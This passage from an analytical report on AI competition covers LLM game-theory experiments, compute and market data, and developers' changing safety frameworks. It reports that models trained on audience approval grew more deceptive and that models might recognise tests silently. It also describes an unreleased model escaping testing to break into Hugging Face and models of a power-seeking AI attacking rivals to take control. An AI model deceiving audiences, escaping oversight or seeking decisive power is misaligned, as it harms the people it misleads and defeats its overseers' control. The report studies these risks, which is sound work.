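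The models' responses to changes in presentation support this interpretation. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken less often, by about 11 percentage points on average. In Chicken, each side wants the other to back down, and the worst result comes when neither does. When given only the payoffs, without a story, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A planner who gave an AI adviser a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described the situation in words.

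Cobben and colleagues also tested five remedies on six models by adding a description of each remedy to the scenario. A trusted mediator that recommends an action to each side raised the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 points, from a baseline of 62%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts and messages made outcomes worse because models that predicted the other side would back down often held firm. The share of games in which neither side backed down rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

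The prompt tells both sides that the mediator is trustworthy, so the mediator's success is only limited encouragement for rival developers, who would have to find one they both trust. Each scenario is also a single decision with nothing at stake for the model. Cobben and colleagues found almost no sign in the models' written reasoning that they recognised a test and changed their behaviour, but a model could do so without writing it down. Pairing different models with each other lowered the rate of best joint outcomes by about 6 percentage points, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

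### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also change the models themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and twenty audience members, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a variant that usually worked better, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about the messages. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

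These are the results for that variant. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

| | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
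| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, though Qwen's deception rate on social media nearly tripled. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining popularity doesn't always require deception.

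El and Zou's abstract combines results from different models, which makes the trade-off look clearer than it is. For example, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

The gains in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The rise in deception depended more on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change.

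This is some of the best evidence for the worry that selection favours AI systems whose faults customers can't see. Nobody rewarded the models for lying, and the audience had no way to check their claims. El and Zou didn't test the effect of returned goods, bad reviews or fines, which a real seller might face. The competition was also narrower than in a real market, since each model trained by choosing between its own drafts and never faced a rival that was learning too. Training on audience approval might have had the same effect without any competitor.

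### Experts playing governments and companies

Players have much more freedom in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. The teams choose which AI research to pursue and take up to two other actions they invent, such as recruiting researchers or blockading Taiwan. They can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

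In at least 39 sessions, some of the players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several patterns that recurred:

- Teams often stole research through cyberattacks, so leads could disappear quickly.
- Companies told governments how important safety was and then neglected it themselves.
- American companies tended to side with the United States, and Chinese companies with China.
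- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.
- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner.

No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, even though many players knew about the risks and the facilitator explicitly offered the choice to delay in almost every game. But a disaster in the game had no real consequences for the players, and the session was nearly over when they made the decision. A player who has spent hours trying to build a technology may just want to see what happens. Real executives would have much more to lose, and they would also have investors and employees pressing them to continue.

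Some of the patterns also come from the rules. The designers wrote the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually lagged behind. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they give no exact counts for most patterns. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about how often these patterns would occur outside the game. It is more useful for finding moves that the formal models leave out, especially theft and military attack, which could make a lead less valuable or more dangerous to hold.

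Outcomes that were good for the world almost always required coordination between the teams, but few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and used the effort that had gone into verification to indicate how easy cheating would be. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The game cannot show how much verification would have prevented this, because the facilitator judged on the spot how easy cheating would be.

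## Whether an early lead becomes permanent: market and compute data

In Intelligence Rising, a team could lose its lead to one cyberattack, and several teams often finished together. The argument that AI development is a trap depends on leads lasting longer than that, so that a developer who gets ahead can use the lead to get further ahead until nobody else can compete.

An early lead could become permanent through several routes, of which the most discussed is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The developer with the best systems would then have the best researchers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a running list of findings on the industry, includes an early sign of this. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. This indicates how heavily the researchers rely on agents,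 but not how much faster their research goes.

A lead could also grow for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer trains a model once, so the training cost per customer falls as it gains customers. It can spend the revenue on more chips and staff for the next model. A rich developer can sign contracts for chips, memory and electricity years in advance, leaving too little for its rivals.

### Why the growth law matters

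Suppose the leader's capability is 1.1 and the follower's is 1, and each grows at a rate that depends only on its own capability. What happens to the 10% lead depends on the growth law:

| Growth per unit of time equals | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| the square root of capability | falls from 1.1 to about 1.02 by time 10 |
| capability | stays at 1.1 |
| the square of capability | 1.22 at time 0.5, 1.83 at time 0.8, 11 at time 0.9 |

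Under the square law, a capability that starts at C grows to C / (1 − Ct) by time t. At time 0.9, a leader that started at 1.1 has reached 110, while a follower that started at 1 has reached only 10. The formula gives the leader infinite capability at about time 0.91, so it must stop being accurate before then, but the lead can become enormous first. Most of the widening happens near the end, so an observer at time 0.5 would see little to worry about.

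Which law applies to AI research depends on whether AI systems get better at finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Nobody has measured this well enough to rule out any of the three laws.

In all three cases the follower reaches each level a little under 0.1 units of time after the leader. This delay never changes, but how far the leader gets in that time does. Most of the data on AI leads are measured in months, but a follower that stays exactly six months behind may be keeping up or falling hopelessly behind, depending on how fast the technology is moving.

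### From a lead to domination

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough for its owner to dominate the world completely. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model attack as one way to reach that position. They ask how likely a single AI is to end up in control, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists, and call this question the "polarity problem".

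In their simplest model, the first such AI prepares an attack on its potential rivals as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how much later the second AI began to develop. With a lag of 60 days and a defence that takes 20, an attack that takes 30 days succeeds and one that takes 100 fails. The defender has to make up for its late start as well as match the attacker's speed. The time each AI needs to become capable of attack or defence cancels out, because both go through it.

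When the lag, defence and attack times are uncertain, the model gives the probability of a single winner. That probability is about 28% if the lag is around 15 days, defence takes around 12 and attack around 30, each with a standard deviation of 3 days. In another example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, and the probability is at least 92%.

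These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that an attack always works against an AI without a finished defence, that nobody bargains, and that there is only one round. The model fits a contest between AI systems better than one between countries. A state with nuclear weapons has a deterrent before any AI attacks it, so its defence time could be close to zero or even negative.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would be safer with several powerful AIs than with one, unless the AIs fought each other constantly. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner brings a 90% chance of disaster, while a large population would probably include some allies. This reasoning holds only if the chances are largely independent. Developers who use similar training methods may produce systems with similar faults, and adding more systems would then help much less.

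Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could dominate the world without attacking anyone. It applies the square law to whole economies: AI and robots produce more AI and robots, so a larger economy grows faster. The country with the largest economy at the start would eventually produce nearly all of the world's output.

Trade among other countries could keep an early lead from becoming permanent. The United States has about 25% of world output, and if everyone else traded freely with each other, their bloc would have 75% and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to avoid being outgrown. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, roughly as Britain's did in the industrial revolution, the US share would rise to about 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more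 than half.

A country that stopped trading would lose access to machines and materials it can't make, but Forethought thinks it might accept a temporary loss if growth were fast enough to recover in months. It might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A single country has less to fear from this than a bloc does, because its government can stop half its economy from breaking away.

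Forethought takes imitation more seriously than these objections. Followers can copy what leaders had to invent, and companies in the leading country would compete to sell their technology abroad. For example, an American AI might instruct workers in German factories, and the robots they built would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The country might then make its temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes.

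A single company would find this harder. In Forethought's example, a company monopolises frontier AI, acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If this capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion and exceed the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If it doubled once a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Forethought originally estimated yearly doubling for the period just after human-level AI, but later judged faster doubling more plausible because software advances alone might greatly improve AI before the company started to build.

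### Who uses and owns the computing power

The company in that example first buys most of the world's AI computing power, or compute. No company is close to that yet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five frontier developers used at the end of 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip:

| | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of world total |
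|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares are based on a world total of 16 million such units in operation, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together the five used about 38% of that total. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and the five's share rises to about half. The rest served smaller developers, users of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and systems such as those that choose advertisements and videos.

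Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and government-backed projects, which Epoch AI says accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from the large cloud companies, which gives the owners considerable power over them. But Google rents chips to Anthropic even though Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic, so owners do not always withhold scarce chips from rivals.

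The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies' officially recorded share was only about 5% at the end of 2025, but smugglers may have brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents (range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). Neither the official figure nor the smuggling estimate counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A Federal Reserve note (2026) likewise treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because little about them is public.

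H100-equivalents compare chips by their highest rated speed, but performance on real workloads also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Totals also don't show how a company uses its compute. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so a rival with half as much compute and few customers could do as much research.

### Chips, contracts and capital

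The supply chain is most concentrated upstream. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats memory, advanced packaging and the most advanced chip production as separate possible bottlenecks, so more factories for one would not increase the supply of finished AI chips if another was the constraint.

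Nvidia dominates chip design, but Google is a serious competitor. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that shipments of Google's chips doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole supply nine months earlier. Start-ups are far behind. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts research papers that mention each chip. The leading start-up, Groq, which Nvidia has since bought, has 264, compared with 6,557 for a single Nvidia gaming card. These counts are a poor guide to sales, especially of chips that large companies use privately. In China, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

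TSMC and Nvidia can dominate chip supply without any one AI developer becoming dominant. They earn more from several rich customers who bid against each other than from one customer who could dictate the price. Competition is in danger if one developer buys so much of their output that the others cannot get enough, most likely through long contracts.

Developers signed many such contracts in 2026. In April, Anthropic agreed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google that will come online over several years. OpenAI added Amazon to its suppliers. Epoch AI thinks these two developers are the most likely cause of tight supply and of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one SpaceXAI data centre and part of another. That deal moves compute towards a leader, but the seller is a competitor that was also planning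 to expand its remaining site. Contract announcements usually omit the terms for cancelling or reselling capacity, so it is hard to tell from them how firmly the contracts shut others out.

Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, they will have about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Their growth would then have to slow to the world's rate. Even this projection ends with two companies holding most of the world's compute, and so far the smaller one is growing faster. *Leading AI companies* finds that Anthropic's spending on compute increases fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

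Spending on this scale makes entry very expensive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's output. These totals include buildings, leases and power contracts, some of them for later years, so they don't measure chip purchases in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that frontier developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits. A newcomer would have to persuade investors to fund similar infrastructure before it had any customers.

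### How long leads have lasted

Having the most compute does not guarantee having the best model. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but it still had to spend heavily to catch up, and its chief executive personally recruited researchers. Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the time, yet in June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

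OpenAI's GPT-4 held the lead for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure makes the contest between companies look closer than it was, because it includes cases where a company beat its own record. In Epoch AI's list of record-holding reasoning models, the first five are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All but Gemini came from OpenAI, so only two of the four changes were between companies. Some leads were also too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone covers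 more than ten points. In November 2026 the top two models still came from different companies, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The index covers few unreleased models, so a developer's private lead could grow without showing in the index if the developer released weaker models or delayed releases.

Developers outside the leading companies are months behind. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In April 2026,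 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

The evaluators disagree partly because they test different things. In cybersecurity, for instance, *Leading AI companies* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind. Another reason is that they convert scores into months differently. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods, which match the follower to the next better frontier model, match it to the next worse one, or compare smooth trends. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

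It is also unclear whether the gap between Chinese and US models is narrowing or widening. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap shrank to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, partly because of export controls on chips. The first gap is a percentage of a benchmark score and the second is a number of months, so they can easily move in different directions.

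Prices for a fixed level of capability would show how quickly a lead loses its commercial value. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year, with declines on other tests ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Those figures are old, and they measure the price per word of output, while newer models often use far more words to answer a question. More recent evidence is indirect. According to *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute now does nearly 80% more agent work. The price of renting a chip has risen, but more slowly than the amount of work the chip can do.

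### Do short leads rule out a permanent one?

Imitation explains much of this record. Researchers publish methods, change employers, and learn from what competitors release. Forethought notes that OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to build when it announced o1 and showed that performance improved with more computing time per answer. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a better one. This practice is called distillation, and American developers are now trying to stop it.

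Followers may need far less compute than leaders. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, and its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5, released more than five months earlier, scored 150 and took perhaps eleven times as many operations, though that estimate is speculative. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with dozens of Chinese competitors that take turns in the lead. Holding back one of these competitors would do little to protect an American lead.

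An early lead has not stopped later entrants from winning customers either. After each company passed $1 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers have had less commercial success, despite being close in capability. The six largest earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

All this is good evidence that no lead so far has been permanent, but weaker evidence about leads after AI systems take over most of the research. Suppose a follower only copies the leader, and its capability grows at a yearly rate equal to three times the gap between them. If the leader's capability grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the follower settles at 75% of the leader's level, about three and a half months behind. If the leader's growth rate triples, the follower falls to 50% of the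 leader's level, but the delay shrinks to under three months. Evaluators who measured the gap in months would conclude that the follower was catching up, even though its capability had fallen relative to the leader's.

A lag of a few months might also be long enough for an attack, though it would hardly matter to a company selling software. In the model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, four months is plenty of time if an attack takes weeks.

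### One winner, a few survivors or many

In an ordinary market, the number of developers that survive depends on how much it costs to stay at the frontier and how similar their products are. Suppose developers together earn $300 billion a year from customers after paying to run their models, and they divide this equally. If each must spend $60 billion a year to keep its models competitive, five can survive. If that cost rises to $100 billion, only three can. The survivors break even in both cases, so a market can have few competitors and still have thin profits.

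If the models are interchangeable, customers choose the cheapest, and developers cut prices until revenue barely covers running costs. The $300 billion disappears, nobody can pay for the next model, and developers drop out until only one is left, which can then raise its prices. Fierce competition can therefore end in a monopoly when entry is expensive. Several developers can survive if their models are good at different things, or if customers find switching inconvenient.

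Markets that are cheap to enter are more likely to have many competitors with thin profits. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model without paying to develop it, so models a few months behind the frontier already have many sellers. Only a handful of developers are at the frontier. Epoch AI cites December 2025 projections that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. Losses like these could result from strong competition or from investing to beat rivals.

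Competitors may also spend their profits trying to take customers from each other, much as the firms in Loury's model overspend in a patent race. Dasdan proves that when firms divide a fixed market revenue and can expand output by working longer hours, under certain conditions they all expand, although all would earn more if none did. Revenue from AI is not fixed at present, so the result is less bleak for developers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

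The data fit a market with a few large developers, close behind one another, better than one with a single winner. If developers believed it would stay that way, they would have less to lose by slowing down, but even a small chance of a permanent lead gives them much more to lose. Suppose a lead is worth $20 billion if rivals soon catch up and $2 trillion if they never do. A developer that thinks the chance of a permanent lead is only 2% values the lead at about $60 billion, three times the value of a lead certain to be temporary, and will spend and take risks accordingly. Seventeen changes of leader will not necessarily lower its estimate of that chance, because it is considering who will lead after AI takes over the research.

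The belief can also help make itself true. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI presented its compute advantage over Anthropic to investors as a reason to back the company. If investors think the company with the most compute will win, they give that company the money to buy more. Its rivals then have to raise similar sums or fall behind, even if they think the investors are wrong.

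## How companies and governments have acted under competition

OpenAI used its lead in compute to raise money, but that doesn't show that competition makes developers less careful. Developers' safety frameworks are better evidence. In these voluntary policies, companies list dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards for models that have them. They date and publish each version, so anyone can see when they added exceptions that depend on what rivals do.

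### Exceptions for rivals

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic weakened this promise in a footnote to the October 2024 version. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the risk.

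In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether" other organizations in the field "adopt similar protocols". It gave its reason in an accompanying announcement, which calls security a "collective-action problem" (Google DeepMind, 2025). A thief can steal a dangerous model from the least secure company that has one, so expensive protection at one company does little good if other companies with such a model have none.

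The "may depend" wording was gone by September 2025, but rivals' models can still affect individual release decisions. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), reviewers who decide whether a model is safe enough to release may consider what is already on the market. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the reviewers can conclude that releasing one more adds little risk.

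In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In Fortune's (2025) coverage of the new framework, critics objected to this clause, among other points. Under a less noticed passage, OpenAI's safety reviewers must consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they assess safeguards, and the three conditions don't apply there.

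Judging each release by the risk it adds can fail even if every company does so honestly. Suppose releasing a poorly protected model adds 10 units of risk when no similar model is available, but only 2 when one already is. A company that accepts at most 3 units would not release such a model first, but it would release one second, and so would every company after it. After five releases the total risk is 18 units, although four of the five companies kept to their limit.

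OpenAI's third condition partly prevents this. If two companies each promise to stay more protective than the other, neither can undercut the other. But a third company that makes no such promise can still lead both to weaken their protections almost to its own level.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if others did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This is close to Hardin's objection to relying on conscience.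 But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic replaced its old promise to delay with two narrower ones. First, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

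These promises resemble the conditional strategies that sustain cooperation in race models, but their conditions are hard to meet. Leads have recently lasted weeks or a few months, and a single secretive competitor would suspend the second promise. Anthropic also promises to try to match any clearly better safeguard that a rival introduces at a similar or lower cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay a model to do so.

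According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Wall Street Journal also attributed the change to competitive pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this explanation leaves a lot out but doesn't seem wrong. He also reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

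In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons, and none of them is simply that rivals were catching up:

- Tests could not establish whether models had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial did not settle how dangerous they were.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which describes that level of security as "currently not possible".

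A company with no rivals would also have had trouble with inconclusive tests and the security standard, but it could have waited until the standard became achievable. Competition therefore probably made an unworkable rule harder to keep. Anthropic's reputation for caution gave it some reason to hide the influence of competition, which makes its admission more believable. On the other hand, blaming competitors is more flattering than saying that the company no longer wanted the rule.

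Anthropic still held back models after dropping the promise. In April 2026 it withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. In November it delayed its next model by six weeks and said it might extend the delay (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's rise is weak evidence that investors do not punish every delay.

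### Shorter tests and safety grades

The best documentary evidence that a rival changed a company's attitude to risk comes from Google. Its executives treated OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an emergency. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its reviews. The presentation is more convincing than a public explanation given years later because Google wrote it for its own staff within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

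The evidence about OpenAI comes mainly from insiders. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The timing suggests that OpenAI was competing for attention, but it may have had other reasons for the date.

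In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to assess new OpenAI models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* connects this reporting with the framework OpenAI revised that month, which relies on automated tests, with deeper reviews where needed. Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, and a small update needs less testing than a new kind of model. But one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months, and a test lasting days could miss similar ones.

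OpenAI has also become stricter, for reasons that had little to do with rivals. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to two models. An unreleased model had escaped during testing and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and another, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Its new monitoring uses about 20% extra compute. OpenAI had not monitored the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company can make this kind of mistake without pressure from rivals, though it probably misjudges more often when it is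 hurried.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, a reorganisation isn't evidence of competition without some explanation of the company's reasons.

Grades from outside reviewers show whether safety practice declined as the race intensified. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, had a panel of experts grade developers twice in 2025:

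| | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |

No company's grade fell, and four rose. The panel and the criteria changed somewhat between editions, so small improvements may not be real. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, and new laws were making them publish more. In both editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses human abilities. The grades therefore don't suggest that safety practice generally collapsed in 2025, but they can't show whether companies would have done better without competitors.

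### The race to the top

Some developers think competition can also make companies more careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it.

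We can use the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, to work out how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose a developer takes staff and customers worth r from a less careful rival. A developer that goes fast against a careful rival then gets 5 − r instead of 5, and one that is careful against a fast rival gets r instead of 0.

- If r is above 2, care is better whatever the rival does, so both developers are careful.
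- If r is between 1 and 2, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. One is careful and one goes fast.
- If r is below 1, both go fast as before.

A moderate reward could therefore keep one careful company in business without making its rivals more careful. That would produce a spread of grades like the one above, but so would differences in how much each company's leaders worry about AI.

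Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see. Outsiders can easily notice a published policy, but they can hardly tell whether a company stopped a test too early. Companies may therefore copy each other's documents more readily than their less visible precautions. Similarly, the models El and Zou trained learned to win over an audience that could not check their claims.

Anthropic's favourite example is the safety framework. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its own. OpenAI's followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind's came in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's, and was the third from a frontier company, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such policies.

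This is real diffusion, but governments probably caused much of it. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Google DeepMind released its first version days before that meeting, and several others appeared in February 2025, just before the deadline. The governments' deadline explains the timing of many of these frameworks, though Anthropic's example may have shaped their content.

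Anthropic's other example is a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced it in May 2025, and some other companies later used similar filters. But OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for models that reached a high level of biological risk, so OpenAI might have built such filters anyway. Amodei also suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that other companies have come to share Anthropic's positions on regulation. They may have been reacting to the same evidence of danger as Anthropic, which by then included Mythos Preview.

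Companies can also weaken safety by copying each other. Three companies added exceptions based on rivals' actions to their frameworks within about six months, though they could have seen the same problem independently.

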